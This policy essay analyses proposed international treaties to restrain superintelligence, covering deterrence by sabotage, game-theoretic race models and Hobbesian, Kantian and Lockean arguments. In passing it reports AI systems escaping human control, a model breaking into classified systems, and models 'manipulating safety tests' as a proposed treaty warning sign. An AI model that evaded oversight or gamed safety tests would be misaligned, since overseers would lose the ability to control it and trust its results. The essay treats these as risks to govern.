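Andrea Miotti, who wrote the 2023 treaty draft and runs the campaign group ControlAI, makes a simpler appeal to self-interest in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Miotti argues that no country benefits if anyone, itself included, builds a technology that could overpower any government's security forces. People decide when to use nuclear weapons, but Miotti expects a superintelligence to pursue its own objectives without human control. Miotti also quotes General Joshua Rudd,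 head of the US National Security Agency (NSA), as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours.

Miotti's conclusion follows easily if nobody can control a superintelligence. A government that thought it could control one would disagree, because it would expect the system to strengthen its security forces. Miotti's argument therefore depends on whether control is possible, and is unlikely to persuade an official who trusts engineers to achieve it.

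Another version of the argument doesn't depend on whether control is possible. Private companies are building these systems, and no government would normally let a company own an army stronger than the state's. An official who trusts the engineers to control a superintelligence still has to ask whose orders it would follow. The government could take over the project, but power would still be concentrated in a few hands, and rival states would probably feel more threatened.

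Miotti wants countries to ban superintelligence at home and to deter outsiders from building it with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. These tools would work best while advanced chips come from a few companies and large data centres are visible from space. Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller chips to make monitoring harder, possibly within a few years. This is a good reason to act early, but it also means a treaty could become less reliable just as superintelligence becomes easier to build.

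### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur, reject both a race for dominance and a voluntary halt. They think a halt would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that tried to dominate the world with AI could expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeded.

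They expect this because no great power would simply wait to find out whether a rival could control its superintelligence. The system could kill everyone if the rival failed to control it, and could leave every other country at the rival's mercy if the rival succeeded.

Sabotage could start with spies reading a company's internal messages, and then insiders or hackers might quietly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail. If that was not enough, a state could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling systems or power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centre or threaten something unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the builder could do little about this. Putting a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring the project's total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders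 could still sabotage the site.

They deny advocating attacks. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and suggesting how to keep it stable, much as Cold War strategists analysed nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war. This is partly fair, but they also recommend that states get better at sabotaging AI projects.

Katzke and Futerman start from almost the same facts as Hendrycks and colleagues, but they think the prospect of attack makes a race more dangerous, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to deter states from racing at all. Which view is right depends on whether a government that expected sabotage would give up its project or try to protect it and finish it sooner.

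### Detection, thresholds and escalation

For deterrence to work, a state has to notice a dangerous project in time. Satellites can show a data centre but not what its computers are doing. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR's researchers could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up, and foreign spies would usually have less information. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that most AI companies are easy to spy on, and that one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging app Slack could be enough. That may be true today, but a company that took the threat of sabotage seriously would improve its security, making its progress harder for rivals to judge.

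It is also hard to say what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to researchers using AI to help them. But AI may take over this work gradually, with no clear point at which it becomes fully autonomous. If rivals wait for full autonomy, they may have only weeks to act, but if they act much earlier, they will be attacking companies for doing what every AI company does. Hendrycks and colleagues say that defining these thresholds is one of the problems with no neat technical solution.

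Escalation is perhaps the most serious problem. The victim of a cyberattack on a power station cannot easily tell whether the attacker wants to stop a training run or is preparing for war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest placing data centres far from cities, agreeing beforehand what each level of attack means, and relying on cyberattacks to avoid the need for missiles. These measures would help, but they conflict with one of the main attractions of covert sabotage, that the victim may blame an ordinary bug. A threat deters people only if they know about it. If an American training run keeps failing and nobody suspects China, the company will try again.

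Sabotage also mostly delays AI development. Engineers can repair a data centre or restart a run from a saved copy, so the saboteur may have to strike repeatedly. Corrupting a training run could even make the finished model less predictable, which would increase the risk of losing control that the sabotage was meant to reduce.

Nuclear deterrence has lasted despite false alarms and close calls, so none of this proves that AI deterrence would fail. But nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after a nuclear attack, which is easy to recognise. Under MAIM, states would have to recognise a danger before it existed and attack first.

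### Whether deterrence needs a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues write that deterrence can stabilise the situation "without lengthy treaty negotiations", as long as states recognise that they can sabotage each other. Yet they also want formal understandings that nobody will fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972. They want inspections too, and perhaps shared off-switches. AI systems might do the inspecting and report whether a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope it will end with states developing superintelligence slowly under joint supervision and negotiating how to share the benefits.

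Deterrence requires much of what an AI treaty would contain. A threat works only if the other side knows what it must not do and believes that it will be left alone if it complies. China cannot obey an unstated American rule, and it has little reason to stop a project if it expects an attack anyway. A written agreement could specify which projects are forbidden and let inspectors confirm that a data centre is only running chatbots. Inspectors allowed inside would learn more than spies, and a government could show that it was complying before anyone attacked by mistake.

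A treaty, in turn, needs some consequence for cheating. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states will break any treaty that has no threat of force behind it. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They think each state would prefer restraint if it could trust the other to do the same, so that fear of restarting the race might be enforcement enough. The possibility of sabotage would exist in either case, because a treaty would not take away anyone's hackers. (Whether using force would be lawful is a separate matter.)

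The agreement could be short. Wagman, a former chair of Israel's authority against money laundering, proposes that the United States and China agree in advance on warning signs that would oblige both to slow down or pause specified work. These could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. The aim is to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that neither side would find it worthwhile. Setting a threshold would still be difficult, but the two governments would be less likely to misread each other if they negotiated one than if each chose its own in secret.

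Smaller countries have another reason to prefer a treaty. Zambia cannot sabotage an American data centre, so under MAIM its safety would depend on other states' spies and willingness to attack. It would also suffer if those states miscalculated.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Frontier AI can affect every state's security before most governments know about it. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newest American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers,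 and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

Britain's cybersecurity agency heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Countries without such close ties may have learned of it only on 2 December, when the NSA issued a public warning. Because the companies are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret, outsiders cannot tell how long the United States had known.

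The case supports the racers' belief that leading in AI can give a government valuable knowledge that others lack, and it also shows why rivals might feel threatened. There is no public evidence that American agencies exploited the weaknesses, but a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether they had. Suspicion was already high. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an expert at a Chinese security company who accused Western countries of turning AI into a weapon. It also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive cyber operations.

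A defence already exists, so this finding is not evidence of a decisive military advantage. About 70% of British internet traffic uses the newer kind of encryption, and other users can switch to it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old ones. He was responding to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described two earlier findings in detail. Neither affected any system in use, which may be why the company felt free to publish them.

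The disclosure also shows the limits of acting alone. The companies noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Chinese models helped researchers find 63 weaknesses in proposed Chinese encryption standards, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), though none of those standards is in wide use yet. This is a good argument against one country holding back while others continue, but a much weaker one against a treaty that restrained them all. Such a treaty might still delay the discovery of flaws that defenders need to fix.

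The American government now has much influence over when other countries hear about such a discovery. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the White House and the companies coordinated their announcements, and that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, stressed the need to preserve American leadership in AI. A treaty could instead require states to warn all parties promptly when AI reveals a weakness in something they all depend on. Sending every government the details would risk leaking them to attackers, so the warning might cover only which systems to replace and how urgently. Zambian banks could use that information, and the obligation would burden the United States and China far less than a limit on what they may train.

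## Which collective action problem a treaty would solve

A state would lose little by accepting a duty to warn others, even if no other state did the same. It could lose far more by accepting a limit on training, because a state that holds back alone may lose the race and still suffer if the winner loses control of its system. Opponents of a treaty often call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and conclude that no government would keep a promise to stop. Katzke and Futerman think states face an assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so.

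Either view could be right, because the two games differ only in how governments rank a few outcomes. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, cites earlier work that treats both games as parts of one family of payoffs, and mentions that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races as both games in 1978. A government can move from one game to the other when what it fears changes, and the two games call for different treaties.

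### A simplified illustration

Suppose two equal states each choose once between pausing and racing to build superintelligence. Winning is worth 1 to a state and losing is worth 0. If both pause, each gets 0.5, because it keeps an even chance of winning safely later. Each state that races adds an independent 15% chance of a catastrophe that lowers both states' payoffs by C. A lone racer wins unless there is a catastrophe.

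C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat. If C is 1, going from defeat to catastrophe is as bad as going from victory to defeat.

When both states race, they avoid catastrophe with a probability of 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%, and each wins half the time. That is worth 0.361 to each, minus a 27.75% chance of losing C. A state's payoffs are therefore:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
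| State pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| State races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.361 − 0.2775C |

If the rival pauses, racing is better when 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, which means C is below 2.33. If the rival races, racing is better when 0.361 − 0.2775C is more than −0.15C, which means C is below 2.83. This gives three cases:

| Value of C | Problem | What a treaty has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.33 | Prisoner's dilemma | Catch cheats and make cheating cost more than it gains |
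| 2.33 to 2.83 | Assurance game | Let each state see that the other is pausing |
| Above 2.83 | Each state pauses whatever the other does | Very little |

At C = 1, a state that secretly races while its rival pauses gets 0.70 instead of 0.50, a gain of 0.20. If inspectors have an 80% chance of catching it, the penalty has to exceed 0.25 to deter it, because 80% of 0.25 is 0.20. That is a quarter of the difference between winning and losing, which would be hard for a trade sanction to match. At C = 2 the gain is only 0.05, so a penalty of just over 0.06 would be enough. The penalty also has to arrive before the cheating state wins, since nobody may be able to punish a state that controls a superintelligence.

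At C = 2.5, a treaty needs no penalty in principle, because a state gets 0.5 if both sides pause and 0.475 if it races alone. But a state that pauses while its rival races gets −0.375, compared with −0.333 if it races too. So a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 63% likely to do the same. Inspections could give it that confidence.

Losing might also be less bad than the example assumes, if the winner shared its medicines and cheap goods. If losing is worth 0.3, an even chance of winning safely is worth 0.65, and the thresholds fall to 1.33 and 1.68. Promising in advance to share the benefits would therefore make a pause easier to sustain, so even a selfish government has a reason to make that promise.

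This assumes that the pause eventually ends with somebody building superintelligence safely. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* instead treats a pause as keeping things as they are, and concludes that how bad it is to lose doesn't affect whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the example, if a pause stays at 0.5 while losing is worth 0.3, the first threshold stays at 2.33, but the second still falls to 1.68. Between the two thresholds is a third game, Chicken, in which each state wants to race if the other pauses and to pause if the other races. Each would try to convince the other that nothing could stop it from racing, and a treaty would have to keep both from committing to race first.

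Governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose losing is worth 0 again, and one state sets C at 1 while the other sets it at 3. The worried state pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival races. The worried state would gain 0.95 from a mutual pause by its own estimate, while its rival would give up only 0.20. The worried state could therefore offer something in return for a pause, such as trade concessions, and still be better off.

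If the worried state sets C at 2.5, it races too, because it expects its rival to. It would do better to persuade the rival that the danger is real, but the rival has good reason to distrust evidence from a competitor that wants it to stop. Evidence from outsiders, such as the UN's scientific panel, might be more convincing. Two states that both set C at 2.5 could also end up in a race that neither wanted, if each believed the other was less afraid.

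### The model of Roussel and colleagues

Roussel and colleagues published a fuller version of this game in May 2026. They let one state be ahead of the other, and they let luck influence who wins. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap (Δ) is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard in things like computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
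- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) is relative to a safe win, which is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) makes the result of the race less predictable.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). This is 50% for equal states and rises with the frontrunner's lead. A state sets its safety level at 1 by pausing or at 0.85 by racing. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), so with σ at 0.1, the racer in an otherwise even contest wins about 82% of the time. Only the winner's safety level determines the chance of catastrophe. A state's expected payoff is then

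chance of winning × [s − (1 − s)C] + chance of losing × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C],

where s is its own safety level and r is its rival's.

Roussel and colleagues identify four strategic worlds. In Preemption, both states race, and the prisoner's dilemma is one version of this. Trust is an assurance game. In Safe Harmony, both states pause without needing reassurance. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

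They chart three settings. For two equal states, their formulas put the boundaries at these values of C:

| Setting | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | Below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Above 8.86 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | Below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | Above 2.16 |
| Smaller advantage, little uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | Below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | Above 5.91 |

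A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier because there is less to race for. More uncertainty (σ) also makes it easier, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chances of winning. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects which one does.

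Subversion appears when one state is well ahead. In the first setting, a frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice. By racing alone, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the laggard accepts the risk and races, while the frontrunner still prefers to pause because it has a good chance of winning safely. A treaty may therefore have to offer a distant laggard something in return for giving up its chance to catch up.

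The assurance game covers a much wider range of C here than in the simplified illustration, mainly because a state has less reason to hold back once another is racing. In the illustration, a second racer nearly doubles the chance of catastrophe. In the first setting of Roussel and colleagues' model, joining the race raises the danger only from about 12% to 15%, and it raises the state's own chance of winning from 18% to 50%. The illustration seems more realistic about the added danger, since any project might lose control of a system before somebody wins, as OpenAI did for a time in 2026.

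Both games also assume that pausing removes the danger completely. If superintelligence still carried a 5% chance of catastrophe after a mutual pause, the first threshold in the illustration would rise from 2.33 to 3.75. As in Bostrom's calculations, much depends on whether researchers could use the extra time to make AI safer.

### Whether perceived danger is rising

States act on the danger they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are shifting in favor of a pause. In March 2023, an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI drew more than 30,000 signatures. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In a poll that year, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Governments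 responded with President Biden's executive order, a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit and a network of AI safety institutes.

The trend has continued since their paper appeared. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.

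This is good evidence that more people are worried, but weak evidence that C has risen, because C is relative to the value of winning, and the progress that frightens people also makes winning look more valuable. The political record is mixed too, since Biden's order is no longer in force and neither the United States nor China signed the appeal led by Finland and Norway. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and campaigns for a prohibition. Stronger evidence would be a government giving up something valuable because it feared losing control of AI.

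### Rivals, secrecy and time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the forerunner of these models. In its model, several teams can each gain speed by giving up safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended and causes no disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a low μ means that cutting corners matters more than skill. Enmity, e, runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses the safety level

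s = μ / (e × n),

or complete safety if the result is above 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams face a 50% chance of disaster and five face an 80% chance. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger altogether. Roussel and colleagues changed the model by letting a catastrophe be worse than any defeat and by making states choose between racing and a complete pause. These changes produced the worlds of Trust and Subversion.

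Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can be harmful. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own. This seems to be an argument against inspections, but the economists Fudenberg and Koh reach almost the opposite conclusion. They model two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible whenever the most capable system gets too far ahead of safety research. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that speeds up can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

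The two results are compatible. The teams in Armstrong's model have no agreement to protect, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. Firms that are already holding back need to know quickly if a rival speeds up. Treaty inspectors could give them that information by confirming whether each side is within the limits, without revealing how good its models are.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that when the danger is moderate, the same two firms might settle into either racing or restraint. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely, but racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance. Funding more safety research may therefore not be enough to end a race.

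*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that repeatedly decide whether to speed up work on AI that could replace people in most economic and military tasks. Each can respond to cheating by accelerating in every later round. The threat of this response deters cheating best if the breakthrough is probably many rounds away and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. If the breakthrough is close, the country that cheats may win before its rival can respond. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic could therefore make a treaty harder to sustain, even as it makes governments more afraid.

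### Why broad treaties tend to be shallow

Most of these models have only two players, but a treaty may need many parties. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, sees "a huge qualitative difference" between prisoner's dilemmas with two players and those with three.

Barrett argues that treaties have to be self-enforcing because no world government can make states join or stay. Each party must prefer staying in to leaving, given how the others would respond. Two countries can hold each other to a deal by threatening to end it. In a larger group, the others may still benefit from cooperating after one country leaves, so their threat to stop is hard to believe. Punishing the country that left usually hurts them too, and it takes a harsher punishment to deter a country with more to gain by leaving.

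In a made-up example, each of ten countries can cut its pollution, which benefits every country by $1 billion a year. If each cut costs the country making it $9.5 billion a year, all ten will sign a treaty, because if one left, the other nine would lose money by continuing and would give up. But each country gains only $0.5 billion a year from the treaty.

If the cut costs just $1.5 billion, full cooperation would bring each country $8.5 billion. But a treaty among all ten would not last, because any country can leave and still benefit while the others keep cutting. Members keep leaving until only two remain, when neither can leave without ending the treaty. This is why Barrett finds that cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve the most. Negotiators can respond by asking for less. Countries then have little reason to leave, so the treaty keeps many members but requires little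 of each.

States can sometimes avoid the trade-off between how many of them join a treaty and how much it requires of them. In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004), the trade-off arises because every party is assumed to accept the same obligations, and it disappears for many problems if obligations can differ. An AI treaty could place strict limits on the United States and China and still attract many other members if it asked a state like Zambia only to register any large cluster of chips.

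Barrett also argues that penalties strong enough to keep states in a treaty will make them comply with it, because the worst a party can do is behave as if it had never joined. This seems wrong for secret AI projects. In the simplified illustration at C = 1, a state that openly leaves a two-party treaty can expect its rival to start racing too, and its payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.08. If it stays in and cheats secretly, its rival keeps pausing, and its expected payoff rises to 0.70. Drafters therefore have more reason to worry about hidden projects than about open withdrawals.

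### Whether AI is easier than climate change

Some dangers need no treaty, because one country can deal with them for everyone. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) calls this kind of protection "single best efforts", and Anomaly's (2009) review of the book gives the example of a system for deflecting asteroids. Slowing climate change depends on the combined efforts of many countries, while eradicating polio requires success in every country. Barrett treats mutual restraint, or agreeing on what states ought not to do, as a separate problem.

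Finding a reliable method for controlling superintelligence would take a single best effort, since one country could discover the method and publish it. Preventing anyone from building superintelligence prematurely requires mutual restraint, because one builder is enough to endanger everybody. But most countries could not build superintelligence if they tried, so the group that has to agree is much smaller than for eradicating polio.

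*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's remark that climate change seems "a dramatically easier problem" than AI, and even climate treaties have disappointed. He is right that the temptation to cheat is greater with AI. A country that secretly burns coal saves some money and warms the planet slightly, but one that secretly builds superintelligence might gain power over all the others.

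Uncertainty about where the danger starts also makes cooperation harder. If everyone knew that one more step would cause a catastrophe, nobody would gain by taking it. But if the threshold could be anywhere within a wide range, each step benefits whoever takes it and adds only a little to the danger everyone shares. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes* (2012) summarises Barrett's research, which found that such uncertainty can lead countries to set weak targets and then fail to meet them. Nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before people lose control of it, so a legal limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP cannot mark a known threshold, but it can still help by giving inspectors a definite number to check.

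The main advantage an AI treaty would have over a climate treaty is AI's supply chain. Almost any country can burn coal, but training frontier AI takes chips that very few companies can produce. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and three companies in South Korea and the United States supply nearly all the fast memory the chips use. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. If the governments with jurisdiction over these companies joined a treaty, they could block supplies to countries that stayed out.

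Barrett describes a similar threat in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its parties agreed to restrict trade with non-parties, so once enough countries had joined, the rest were better off joining too. The threat was believable because the parties did not want the banned production to move abroad. Parties to an AI treaty would likewise worry about training runs moving abroad, so they would have a reason to withhold chips even if they lost sales. In lecture slides on climate, Barrett (2016) calls the international system "very bad at enforcement" but "very good at coordination". Linking access to chips to membership would rely on coordination, because each country would want to join as long as enough others did.

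Control over chip supplies gives the parties less power over the United States and China, the two states that matter most. Both already own large numbers of chips, and China is developing its own chip industry. Nearly all the essential suppliers are in the United States or in places that depend on it for protection, so the Chinese government would probably see a cut-off as an American weapon. The same penalty would be much harder to use against the United States. A balanced treaty would need another penalty for American cheating, such as allowing China to resume training.

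Getting the rest of the world to join a treaty looks easier for AI than for climate change, but ensuring that the leading states comply looks harder. The supply chain might make a broad treaty possible if the United States and China first reach a deal with each other. The supply chain will be less useful for this purpose if other countries learn to make advanced chips.

### Limits of the models

States don't make decisions the way players in a game do, so a treaty could be in a state's interest and still fail because it was not in the interest of the people who had to sign it. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interests. AI companies may lobby against limits that would benefit the country as a whole. A commenter on the forum post adds that a leader might hope superintelligence would arrive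 in time to save them from ageing.

The payoffs are also guesses. *Against racing to AGI* presents the race as an assurance game by giving each state 5 points for mutual restraint and 3 for racing alone. If racing alone were worth 6, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The assumed risk matters just as much. In the simplified illustration, the first threshold rises from 2.33 to 9 if each racer adds a 5% chance of catastrophe instead of 15%, and falls to 0.67 if each adds 30%. A government cannot use the models to determine which game it is in, but it can use them to see which beliefs would make a treaty hold.

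Negotiators who are unsure which game they face should probably prepare for the prisoner's dilemma. A treaty without penalties would fail in that game. Penalties do little harm in an assurance game because, as Barrett notes, a sanction that works never has to be used. But strict inspections and penalties are harder to negotiate, and a government that already wants to pause might lose years arguing over them.

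Self-interest also leaves out most of the people at risk. About four fifths of humanity lives outside the United States and China, and in these games their deaths count only as far as one of the two governments cares about them. Both governments could rationally race while exposing the teacher in Lusaka to a 27.75% chance of catastrophe. Anomaly warns against confusing what everyone wants with what is desirable according to some moral theory, and the two can differ here. If the argument from basic rights is sound, a government owes the teacher a serious effort to reach an agreement even when racing would serve its own interests. It would then have a reason to accept inspections and penalties that make racing less attractive to itself and its successors.

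## Is a treaty between states like the founding of a state?

States that promise each other to limit AI have no police force above them to enforce the promise. According to a long tradition in political philosophy, individuals once had the same problem and solved it by founding governments. A supporter of a treaty can argue that people without a common authority are insecure and gain by submitting to one, so states that endanger each other with AI should likewise submit to a common limit.

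Scholars call this inference the domestic analogy. Hidemi Suganami's *Reflections on the Domestic Analogy* (1986) quotes the international relations scholar Hedley Bull, who defines it as the argument that because individuals must "stand in awe of a common power" to live in peace, states must do the same. This argument combines the claim that states have the same problem as individuals with the claim that they need the same remedy, and a person can accept one without the other. Grewal points out in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* (2016) that Thomas Hobbes, the philosopher most closely associated with the analogy, thought states had the same problem as lawless individuals but never proposed a government over them.

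### Hobbes and the covenant

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes describes the state of nature, in which people live with no common authority over them. They are roughly equal in that even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. They want many of the same things and cannot be sure of each other's intentions, so the safest course for each is to strike first. Hobbes calls this condition a war even on days when nobody fights, much as a spell of bad weather includes dry hours. People farm and build little because they cannot count on keeping the results.

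On Grewal's reading, fear causes more of this trouble than greed does. People fight mainly because they disagree about what threatens them and each has to judge for themselves.

Hobbes thinks people can reason their way out of the state of nature. Each should give up the freedom to do whatever seems necessary for survival, as long as the others do too, since anyone who gave it up alone would be exposed to attack. A mutual promise is not enough, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". So everyone agrees with everyone else to authorise one person or assembly to judge and act for them all.

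Much of this fits two governments racing to build superintelligence. Neither Chinese nor American officials can easily tell whether the other country's training runs will produce a better chatbot or a weapon. Racing and sabotage are both ways of striking first. Most governments would consider a treaty only on Hobbes's condition that the others disarm too.

But a treaty is much weaker than Hobbes's covenant. States that sign one keep their armies and still judge for themselves whether the others are complying, whereas Hobbes's people hand both powers to a sovereign who promises them nothing in return. Anyone who takes Hobbes literally should think all the draft AI treaties require states to give up too little.

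### Kant's duty and Kant's league

Hobbes's bargain has little appeal for a state that expects to win the race. Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) gives a reason to leave the state of nature that applies to the winner as well. Kant argues that people without a common law wrong each other simply by living side by side, even if nobody attacks, because each person's safety depends on what the neighbours happen to think right. Leaving the state of nature is therefore a duty of right, meaning one that others may enforce. Kant says people may force a neighbour either to join them under a common law or to move away.

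Kant's *Doctrine of Right* (1797) extends the duty to states, which must leave their lawless condition even if none has yet done wrong. On this view, the teacher in Lusaka has a complaint before any AI system causes harm, because a few foreign companies and governments decide how much danger the teacher lives with. The teacher would still have this complaint if the United States meant well and were certain to win the race.

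Kant nevertheless preferred a league of free states to a world state. His writings give several reasons:

- A single state would merge its member nations into one nation, when the aim was to secure the rights of separate nations.
- States already have lawful constitutions of their own, so other states have no right to force them into a larger one.
- A government over such a vast territory could not protect its members. It would become a despotism or break up, and war would return.
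- States do not want a world state, and "reject in practice what is correct in theory".

The worries about merging nations and governing vast territories hardly apply to a body that supervises data centres. States are as reluctant in 2026 as they were in 1795, but Kant did not think their reluctance removed the duty. He offered the league as a "negative surrogate" for a world republic, the best that states would accept. In an earlier essay he had gone further and called for enforceable public laws to which every state must submit, according to an article on E-International Relations.

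Kant admitted that his league would always be in danger of collapse. Members could dissolve it at any time, so they would have to keep renewing it. This is a serious weakness in dealing with superintelligence. A league against war can fail and be replaced, as the League of Nations was by the United Nations, but states might not get a second chance after someone built an AI system that nobody could control.

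### Locke on unchecked rulers

John Locke argues in *The Second Treatise on Government* (1690) that a bad ruler can be worse than no ruler, and that no rational person would leave the state of nature to be worse off. He thinks someone at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others is in more danger than someone exposed to 100,000 separate individuals, each of whom they could fight on equal terms. He concludes that people would submit only to a government that rules by settled, published laws.

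This objection is especially strong against an international body that has its own superintelligence. Miotti's 2023 draft could eventually let an international agency build one. If that agency then controlled the only superintelligence, every state would be in the position of Locke's subject. A body that only inspected data centres would be far less dangerous, though members would still need some protection against abuse of its powers.

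Locke says the state of nature lacks a settled law, an impartial judge and the power to carry out judgments. A new state has to supply all three. A treaty could supply the law, such as a limit on training compute, and the judge, such as inspectors whom both sides trust, while its members kept their own armed forces. Locke would say that its members were still in the state of nature, because they had no common power to appeal to. But he held that promises bind people even there, because "truth and keeping of faith belongs to men, as men".

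### How states differ from people

Hobbes noticed the largest gap in the analogy. He wrote that kings are always in the "posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. But because kings protect the industry of their subjects, their rivalry does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a government. A farmer whose country has hostile neighbours can usually still farm. The National Interest's *What Hobbes Really Said* concludes that Hobbes never intended a strict parallel. Once people have a state, their lives are safer and they have much less reason to threaten foreigners.

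Bull developed the point in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). Unlike a person, who has to sleep and can die from a single blow, a state can keep watch all night and often survives a defeat. States also trade and follow a good deal of law without a world government. Even within a country, people keep the peace out of habit and mutual interest as well as fear of the police. *Class on Hedley Bull*, a set of teaching notes, adds the example of stateless societies in which clans keep order through shared customs and solidarity.

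Bull's argument works well for the smaller harms of AI, such as cyberattacks, because a country can recover from them as it can from a border war. But the argument is weak for extinction, which no state would survive and no army could protect people from.

Charles Beitz, an American political theorist, tested the analogy more systematically. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1999), first published in 1979, Beitz argues that states would have to meet four conditions to be in a Hobbesian state of nature, and that they do not meet them. Frontier AI changes some of the answers:

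| Condition | Ordinary relations between states | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| States are the actors | Only partly, since companies and international bodies matter too | Even less true, because private companies build the systems |
| Their power is roughly equal | No | Perhaps for the United States and China, but not for most others |
| They can run their affairs independently | No, because their economies are entangled | No, because a few countries make the essential chips |
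| They cannot rely on each other to keep rules without an enforcer | Mostly false | Closer to true, because cheating is easier to hide and could bring a huge advantage |

Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, argues that AI is shifting economic and political power from governments to companies. Companies released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University's AI Index counted in 2022. Chesterman compares today's technology giants with the East India Company, which once controlled half of world trade and had its own army. AI companies, however, have no soldiers to defend their data centres against the police, and they need land, electricity and chips. Governments can still act for these companies in a treaty, but only if they are willing to control the companies at home.

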